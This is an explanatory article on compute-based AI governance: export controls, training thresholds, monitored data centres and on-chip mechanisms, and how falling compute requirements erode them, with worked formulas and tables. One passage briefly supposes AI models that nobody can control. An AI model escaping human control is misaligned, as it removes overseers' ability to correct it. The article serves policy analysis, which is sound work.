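# How the balance of algorithms, data and compute affects chip-based AI governance

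## Why does AI governance focus on chips?

AI governance consists of the laws, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Some of it works through hardware. Governments decide who may buy the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size, and consider ways to monitor the buildings that house the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union imposes extra obligations for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. These policies are based on the assumption that an advanced AI system takes a great deal of computing to make. Better algorithms and better data, which customs officers cannot inspect, both reduce that amount, so the future of chip-based governance depends partly on them.

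### One model, three inputs

The language model Apertus is a convenient example because its developers published so much about how they made it. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a supercomputer named Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) places Alps among Europe's largest systems for open science.

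The algorithm specifies a neural network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights", and a procedure for training it. During training, the network predicts the next token in a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The data is 15 trillion tokens of text in many languages. The compute is the arithmetic that training requires, or the hardware capacity that performs it.

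Researchers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware.) There are two ways to do the count. The first starts from the model. As the network makes its guess, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections takes about four operations more. That gives the standard approximation, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models:

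Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For Apertus the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for these N includes only the active weights. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, but its N is 13 billion.

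The second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the chips' average speed by the total time they ran. *EngGPT2* (2026) does this for a much smaller model, to classify it under EU rules, and arrives at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP from about 250,000 chip-hours. The average speed is the difficult part, because chips in a real training run fall well short of their advertised peak. In the main runs documented in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus's successor ran at between 20 and 33 percent of peak speed. Each method can be used to check the other. The original Apertus run took around 6 million chip-hours, so a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies an average of just under a third of peak speed, which is about what one would expect.

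That much computation leaves a physical trace. The developers estimate that a clean training run would occupy 4,096 chips for about 90 days and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The finished model, by contrast, is a file of roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive.

### From the triad to compute

Computer scientists had long divided machine learning into algorithms, data and compute when Ben Buchanan, a scholar of security and technology, brought the division to policymakers in 2020. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which he wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the same year. OpenAI's engineers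 gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, designed a network with 175 billion parameters and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

Buchanan offered the triad as a policy guide that governments could use to work out which of AI's three inputs they can influence. His own answer, in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* the same year, was compute. He argued that policymakers gave data and algorithms enormous attention, although China did well in both, and treated compute as a boring commodity when it was a "powerful point of leverage between nations".

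In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traced his conviction about the importance of compute to the scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers train it with more compute. He joined the White House in 2021 and helped put the chip controls in place in 2022. The case for chips therefore began as an empirical bet on what drives AI progress. The fullest argument that chips are also the easiest input to govern came later.

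### What makes compute governable

That statement comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers from universities, non-profits and industry, several of them at OpenAI. They base their case on four properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it and two users cannot have the same operation at the same time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that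 only the Dutch firm ASML builds. NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. Those market figures date from 2020 to 2023, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

None of the other inputs does as well on all four counts. Sastry and colleagues rate them as follows, with the trained model alongside:

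| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind the low scores is hard to fault. Once someone has published a dataset or a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are also hard to contain. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models come to around a terabyte. A system that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a handful. Much of compute governance therefore concentrates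 on training, when a single developer most needs a large, conspicuous mass of hardware. A regulator who waits until copies are circulating has to find them on small clusters anywhere in the world.

Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what the chips inside are doing. They also warn that governments and large companies could abuse the power to grant and refuse compute. They would therefore confine controls to data-centre AI chips, which they estimate made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

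### Four kinds of lever

American export controls restrict access to chips above set performance levels and to the equipment for making them. They constrain a developer only if it has no good alternative to buying the listed chips. A developer might smuggle chips in, rent them abroad through a cloud service, connect a larger number of weaker ones, buy from a domestic manufacturer, or find a way to need fewer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls include no way to detect or prevent smuggling, renting abroad, or combining weaker chips.

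A training compute threshold attaches a duty or a ban to any training run above a given number of FLOP, without restricting who can own chips. The EU's AI Act has one, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. For a threshold to work, models above it must be riskier than models below it, and this must remain true as methods improve. Developers must also count their FLOP honestly, and Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US ever set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report.

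A more demanding scheme relies on monitored data centres. In the plan that Barnett analyses, which builds on a draft international agreement from 2025, states move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into supervised facilities, forbid training above a threshold and verify one another's compliance. The plan works only if advanced models need a large, monitored cluster to train, anything a developer can train below the threshold is harmless enough to ignore, and monitors can tell training from other work. According to Ansari, software that reads power draw, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads.

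The remaining option is to build the rule into the chip. Proposals include a meter that counts operations, a check on the chip's location, and a licence that a regulator must keep renewing. In one design, a chip whose licence lapses falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) contrasts such devices with export limits, which cap the whole chip permanently, whereas a built-in control can leave it at full speed until there is a reason to intervene. These devices have to resist tampering by owners with physical access to the chip. They also need time to take effect, because chips that contain them must replace older ones while dangerous training still depends on chips of that class.

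Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four grades of readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. Cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls are deployable now. Software that locates a chip by timing its replies to known servers is near-term. On-chip metering, off-switches and cryptographic proof of what a training run did still need research, and a scheme requiring several governments to jointly approve a training run is speculative. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because the tools that rival states would need in order to trust each other are mostly the least mature. Ansari adopts an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and four more years to deploy it widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The grades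 are based on a review of published work, not hardware tests, but Ansari took the more cautious reading where sources disagreed.

### Software progress and the erosion of control

From the start, the case for governing compute included a warning that progress in hardware and software "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms", as Sastry and colleagues put it. They argued that governing compute works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They saw all three conditions weakening. Better algorithms were reducing the operations needed, better chips were reducing the price of each operation, and new training methods were making it easier to split one run across several sites.

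Their advice to leave consumer hardware alone makes the problem worse, because once a capability needs little enough compute, people can use it on machines the rules don't cover. The rules never covered some specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a sixtieth of what Apertus took. Their remedy is to use governable compute, while it lasts, to build defences against what ungovernable compute will later make possible. Buchanan told ChinaTalk something similar about America's lead in computing power, saying that it gives the country time but that the country gets no credit for that time if it wastes it.

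Two terms make the erosion easier to describe. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, thanks to better algorithms and better data together. Many authors call the whole of it "algorithmic progress", a label that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats as a probable misnomer, since better data may account for most of the gain. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement in one number:

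Effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose better software made training four times as efficient. A developer could then match Apertus with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the same 4,096 chips for about three weeks or about a thousand chips for the original three months. A developer who kept the old compute budget would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could expect a better model. This example assumes that the gain is the same at every scale of training, a simplification that Epoch AI questions. Most estimates of software progress are several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error.

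Of the two factors in that product, a government can limit only chips, which pass through factories and ports. It can't limit the efficiency gain, which spreads through papers, code and people who change jobs. One hypothesis is therefore that the less a capability depends on compute, the less chip-level controls can limit it. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible.

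Heim, Anderljung and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that efficiency gains make any given level of capability cheaper to reach. They add that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute. If so, a policy meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach weakens every year, while a policy aimed at the leading developers may weaken much less.

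## How do cheaper training methods weaken controls on chips?

A government may restrict chips to keep a capability rare, so that very few people anywhere can build, for example, a model that guides a novice through making a pathogen. It may instead want to keep its own developers ahead of a rival's. The monitored data centres that Barnett analyses serve the first aim. This monitoring fails as soon as one unmonitored group trains a dangerous model, even if the leading companies are far ahead by then. Export controls mostly serve the second aim, and they can work even if the rival's models keep improving, as long as the exporter's models improve just as fast.

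Ansari calls the steady fall in compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance. It mainly threatens the first aim, because a country that only wants to stay ahead can use the better methods itself.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this difference. It has two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing and gets b operations, at a rate that depends on the price-performance of hardware (f_h). The developer then uses those operations to train a model and gets performance p, at a rate that depends on the efficiency of the algorithms (f_a):

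b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a model's technical score, such as its accuracy on a test. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code. As compute increases, performance tends to rise smoothly, but capabilities can appear abruptly.

Training gets cheaper as both chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months. Over four years, those rates give a fourfold gain from chips and a 40-fold gain from algorithms. The combined gain is about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold fall in cost.

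As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They illustrate both effects with a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By the time the smaller firm has X, the large company may have moved on to a more dangerous capability Y.

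The basic version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can only use models they have trained themselves. Under those assumptions, capabilities spread while the leader stays in front. The leader discovers a dangerous capability some time before it reaches careless or malicious people, and Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. In their summary for policymakers, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz advise governments to use that period to build defences. They add that it may sometimes be rational to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

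### How long can a capability stay rare?

How much time a limit on compute can buy depends on three numbers. Suppose a capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and software progress divides that requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is C₀/gᵗ. A cluster that escapes monitoring and can supply U operations becomes large enough when the requirement has fallen to U, which happens after

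t = ln(C₀/U) / ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The draft treaty behind Barnett's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides a realistic value for U. It would allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 16 running for a year at 40 percent of peak supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times what Apertus took, the cluster would have to run for about 500 years with today's methods.

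Software progress shortens the wait dramatically:

| Software progress per year (g) | Wait with the same 16 chips | Wait with the same budget, if it buys 1.3 times more compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | 5.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

These are the times until the run becomes feasible, and the run itself takes another year. The rates are assumptions. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and 1.5-fold is a slower case included for comparison. The true rate matters a great deal for policy, because a government with 15 years to prepare can build institutions that it couldn't build in 18 months.

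Because the formula takes the logarithm of C₀/U, tightening the limit by a given factor only adds a fixed delay. Cutting the permitted cluster from 16 chips to one adds two and a half years at 3-fold progress and 14 months at 10-fold. If the capability needs ten times more compute than expected, that adds about two years at 3-fold and exactly one at 10-fold. To keep a capability the same number of years away, a government would have to divide the limit by g every year. The draft agreement acknowledges this. At 3-fold progress, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also falls by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. A limit that started at 16 chips would reach a single chip in two and a half years.

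Barnett points out that falling compute requirements also cause problems in monitored data centres. A dangerous training run that once needed far more compute than the legal threshold eventually falls below it, so a government has to lower the threshold even if it can monitor every chip. Lowering the threshold doesn't help with small clusters, because nobody monitors them.

The right-hand column of the table describes a developer limited by money. Chips improve, so the same $500,000 buys more compute each year, and the denominator in the formula becomes ln(1.3 × g). The yearly factor of 1.3 is somewhat cautious. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, the precision common in AI training, doubled every 1.43 years while their prices doubled about every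 five. Together, these trends imply about 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At 49 percent a year, the wait at 3-fold software progress falls from 5.6 years to 4.1.

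Whether cheaper hardware matters depends on how a government writes the rule. If the rule sets a limit in H100-equivalents, a chip that is twice as fast uses up twice as much of the allowance, so better chips make the permitted cluster cheaper but not more powerful. If the rule counts chips or dollars, or if the developer is hiding the cluster, the right-hand column applies. At the faster rates of software progress, the two columns are nearly the same because hardware contributes little to the total.

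Assuming a steady g is convenient but probably unrealistic. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements 7.2-fold by itself. At 3-fold annual progress, another invention of that size would shorten the wait by 1.8 years, perhaps with little warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons why g might rise: developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run without waiting for a factory to build anything, and AI systems may automate work on algorithms relatively early because it is ordinary research and engineering.

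All of these waiting times assume that people have to train the model themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't apply if the leader publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Anyone who downloads the weights skips the cost of training, as do thieves who copy them from a company's servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because the comparison uses benchmarks and the makers of small models are more likely to optimise for those, but it is still far shorter than most of the waits in the table. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a position paper from researchers at RAND, argues on similar grounds that governance built around large amounts of compute is poorly equipped for capabilities that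 developers can compress into small models.

A policy that uses chip controls to keep a capability rare also needs a separate policy on published and stolen model weights. If leading developers release their weights within a year, it makes little difference whether someone could have trained a similar model on an unmonitored cluster in three years or in fifteen.

### How long does a lead last?

Suppose a leading country has R times as much training compute as its rival. If a new method makes both three times as efficient, each country's effective compute triples and the ratio between them is still R. In this simple case, shared software progress does not reduce the lead as a ratio.

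It does change the lead in time, meaning how long ago the leader had as much effective compute as the rival has now. If effective compute grows G-fold a year for both sides, then

lag = ln(R) / ln(G) years

G is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by software progress. Pilz and colleagues note that the compute behind the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. With fourfold growth in compute, 3-fold software progress gives G = 12, and 10-fold progress gives G = 40. Take a leader with eight times the rival's compute, an illustrative figure and not a measurement of any two countries:

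| Software progress per year (g) | Growth of effective compute (G) | Rival's lag at R = 8 | Wait until 16 unmonitored chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6 | 14 months | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 12 | 10 months | 5.6 years |
| 10-fold | 40 | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 240 | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The time a capability stays rare falls by a factor of ten between the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and the fastest, while the rival's lag falls by a factor of three. The lag is less sensitive because fourfold growth in compute keeps it short even when algorithms improve slowly. If compute stopped growing and only software improved, the lag would be much longer (almost two years at 3-fold progress) and would also fall by a factor of ten over the same range.

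A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a weaker lead. The leader has eight times the rival's effective compute at every rate in the table, and in a direct contest between their models that ratio may matter more than the lag. The lag matters when the leader has to do something slow with its head start. For example, if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, companies need months to repair them before the rival's models find the same flaws, and faster progress leaves them less time. At G = 40, the leader would need 22 times the rival's compute to restore a ten-month lag.

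The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and that their compute grows equally fast, but either assumption could be wrong. Suppose G is 12 and the leader has secret methods that make its training three times as efficient. The effective ratio then rises from 8 to 24, and the lag is 15 months. If the rival has the threefold advantage instead, the lag drops below five months, and an eightfold advantage would eliminate it. Differences in compute growth change the lag more gradually. If the rival's compute grows threefold a year while the leader's grows fourfold, the lag lengthens by about six weeks every year. Some methods also improve efficiency more at large scale than at small, which would favour whoever has more chips.

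Pilz and colleagues expected these departures to help the leaders. The biggest developers had raised their spending much faster than everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Secrecy had also grown. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms when it announced the model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Several companies were designing their own chips, which they could use earlier and more cheaply than their customers could. However, methods still leaked, employees changed jobs, and competitors made the same discoveries independently.

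A small lead in performance can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the use. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading or litigation, whoever has the slightly better model may get most of the reward. In winner-takes-all markets, a leading company can keep its position even after losing its technical advantage, because customers have built their work around its products and switching is expensive. This could protect the company's profits, but it probably wouldn't help a government concerned about a rival's military models, because a military can use a model without having to win customers for it.

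Performance ceilings, however, reduce the advantage of having more compute. Programs that read handwritten digits have exceeded 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a leader with a thousand times more compute can hardly improve on that. Smaller developers therefore keep getting closer. If many important capabilities have such ceilings, a lead in compute will eventually stop producing an advantage in them.

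### Can a small budget catch up with the frontier?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that ceilings are common enough for this to happen widely. They imagine two developers who each begin with a $1,000 training run. One spends $1,000 on every later model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient.

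The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Gundlach and colleagues take the relation between loss L and effective compute C from published scaling laws:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the lowest loss any model could reach, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above 1.7, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

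With these numbers, the big spender's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years and then shrinks. By the tenth year it is about 0.09, even though the big spender is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the small one. Gundlach and colleagues describe the years of large advantage as a "governance window", during which regulators can concentrate on a few powerful organisations. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous.

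How soon the window closes is uncertain. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. Gundlach and colleagues also examined data on real models, which they judged inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use were quickly catching up with the best available. But among models of a fixed size, rather than a fixed price, the gap looked constant or even growing. The theory also applies most naturally to models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models heavily by trial and error and on text that other models generate, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result still holds under these methods.

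There is a further difficulty with loss, which is that nobody wants it for its own sake. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, asked which other measures of capability behave in the same way. Let P(C) be any measure that rises smoothly, or at least never falls, as effective compute C increases. One developer's effective compute grows b-fold a year and another's grows a-fold, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. They call the measure meek if

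P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such a and b and every starting level C₀. In plain terms, the gap eventually vanishes even though the gap in compute keeps growing exponentially. If the gap doesn't vanish, the measure is "mighty".

Two theorems sort the measures. Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same limit and the laggard just takes longer. A measure without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The second theorem needs a mild condition that rules out erratic growth.)

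The double logarithm comes from exponential growth in compute. If two developers' compute grows as aᵗ and bᵗ, the logarithms are t × log a and t × log b, which move apart over time but keep a fixed ratio of log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The gap between the developers therefore stays constant on a measure that grows like log log C, where C is compute, and can close only on a measure that grows more slowly. Very little does, since log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 when compute rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. For practical purposes, the developer with the most compute keeps its lead in any capability that has no ceiling.

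Whether a capability has a ceiling can depend on who is using it. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. Success can't exceed 100 percent, so this engineer will find less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one as models improve. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable rate of failure. Task length has no maximum, so this engineer will keep paying for frontier models.

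Both could be using the same two models. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the cheap model fails on 1 percent of steps while the expensive one fails on 0.1 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90 and 99 percent of the time, a modest difference. But the cheap model's chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps, and the expensive model's at about 690. If both failure rates then fall tenfold, the gap in success rates on the ten-step task almost disappears, while the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to 6,200.

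This has already happened in chess, where any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A supercomputer therefore gives no advantage to someone who only wants to beat humans, though it may still help against other chess programs.

The theorems describe the long run, which can be far away. Fogelson and colleagues apply their growth rates to a trend in which the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every seven months. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The fixed-budget developer then moves along the trend at 55 percent of the frontier's speed, so after ten years it is four and a half years behind. With their constants, the gap in success rates on four-hour human tasks, a bounded measure, peaks at about 47 percentage points around 2028 and falls below ten points only around 2033. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts,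 but if the curves are roughly right, a government that controls chips could have a substantial advantage for a decade even in capabilities that will eventually spread to everyone.

The argument also assumes that the low-budget developer continues to benefit from better chips and methods. Secrecy at the leading companies would slow convergence but wouldn't prevent it unless shared progress stopped entirely. If revenue stops justifying exponential growth in spending at the frontier, the gap in compute may also begin to shrink.

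Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on compute can maintain a lasting gap where further gains in performance keep mattering, but only a delay where they don't. The same distinction suggests which dangers will spread. Some harms become possible once a model is good enough, and further improvement adds little. These plausibly include helping someone reproduce a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Small developers will eventually reach those thresholds, and chip controls can only delay them. Other dangers grow with the attacker's resources, such as how many targets a campaign can hit at once, how quickly it exploits a new flaw, and how well it adapts to defenders' responses. In these areas, a well-resourced state is likely to remain more dangerous than a small group.

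Many real threats combine both kinds. A small group might acquire a competent hacking model and still fail because banks and power companies defend themselves with better ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers may be able to use their lead to build such defences. They warn that this could fail in biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They raise a similar problem about models that nobody can control. The leading developers might recognise the danger and refuse to build one, but as efficiency improves, more and more people become able to build one themselves.

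## How much does each input contribute to AI progress?

The rate of software progress mainly determines how soon 16 unmonitored chips could train a dangerous model. Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year is wide partly because its two ends measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a statistical model of language models built between 2012 and 2023, and the 60-fold figure from tracking the cheapest models that reached given scores between 2023 and 2025.

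Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they measure how much models improved, estimate how much of that improvement extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines don't explain. Any error in the compute estimates also becomes an error in the estimate of software progress.

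### Fitting a formula to past models

The classic estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N, its number of training tokens D and its release date. With t as the number of years since a starting date, the formula is

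L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

E is the lowest possible loss, and the exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as developers add weights and data. The two exponential terms represent software progress, which also lowers loss over time, so that a model from 2023 does better than a model of the same size from 2018.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year, which most people round to threefold. They still concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than software had. A later calculation with updated data widened the confidence interval for software progress to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

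The formula uses the same software quality for every developer in a given year. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers' software actually differs in quality, and that ignoring this can distort the result. Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their software is. If those with the best software use smaller datasets, models trained on less data will do surprisingly well, and the formula will underestimate how much additional data helps. A year of software progress will then appear to be worth an implausibly large increase in data, so software progress will look too fast. If the developers with the best software instead use the largest datasets, the formula will overestimate how much data helps, and software progress will look too slow.

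Whitfill found a sign that the estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is b divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. This rate is an exponent, so if the whole estimate needed the same correction, growth of threefold a year would fall to about 13 percent a year, and the 16 unmonitored chips would need about 50 years instead of 5.6.

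Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the historical data could disagree for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the size of the models in their data. Still, the error could be large in either direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could appear as 16.5 percent or as 93 percent, depending on whether better methods coincided with more data or less. Experiments that deliberately assign methods and compute would avoid the problem, but they are expensive at the scale that matters.

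A newer statistical estimate uses capabilities instead of loss. Individual tests are a poor yardstick over long periods, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many overlapping tests into one scale, which Epoch AI now maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers assume that a model's place on the scale, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, F:

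C = k × log(F) + s

They estimate k from families of models that share a method but differ in size, mainly three generations of Meta's Llama. Any rise in s over time is software progress. Their main estimate of this progress is 6-fold a year, but the estimate ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family they use to estimate k. Another way of fitting the same formula gives 20-fold. The problem is similar to the one with β. If they underestimate the benefit of extra compute, they overestimate the benefit of better software.

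### Tracking the cheapest model

The other approach needs much less theory. A researcher picks a score and lists, in order of release, the models that reach it. The researcher then keeps each model that took less training compute than any before it, and measures how quickly the lowest training compute falls over time.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten widely used tests, and calculated a separate rate for each of a dozen score levels. The weighted mean of those rates, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60-fold a year, and the median was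 16-fold. Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example of progress at this speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run despite being smaller, so some of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead.

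The method is fragile because each line runs through only a handful of models. In Scher's data, one score level gave a rate of 2-fold a year and another gave 30,000-fold. Anson Ho gives a more extreme example in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. The difference arose because OpenAI used its compute more efficiently than xAI did, but treating it as a month of progress would imply that compute requirements fall 244-million-fold a year.

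A critic of Scher's analysis argued that this kind of comparison drove the whole result. Many people believe that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were trained inefficiently and used huge amounts of compute to compensate. When a model like that is the first to reach a score, the next efficient model to reach it makes software progress look very fast. Scher repeated the analysis without either model, and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold (the unrounded headline figure) to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

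The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the rates varied too much to trust. There were other reasons to expect an overestimate, such as developers tuning newer models to popular tests. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year, not far from Scher's 20-fold. Both thought threefold was too low for the rate at which later developers catch up.

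### Catching up and moving ahead

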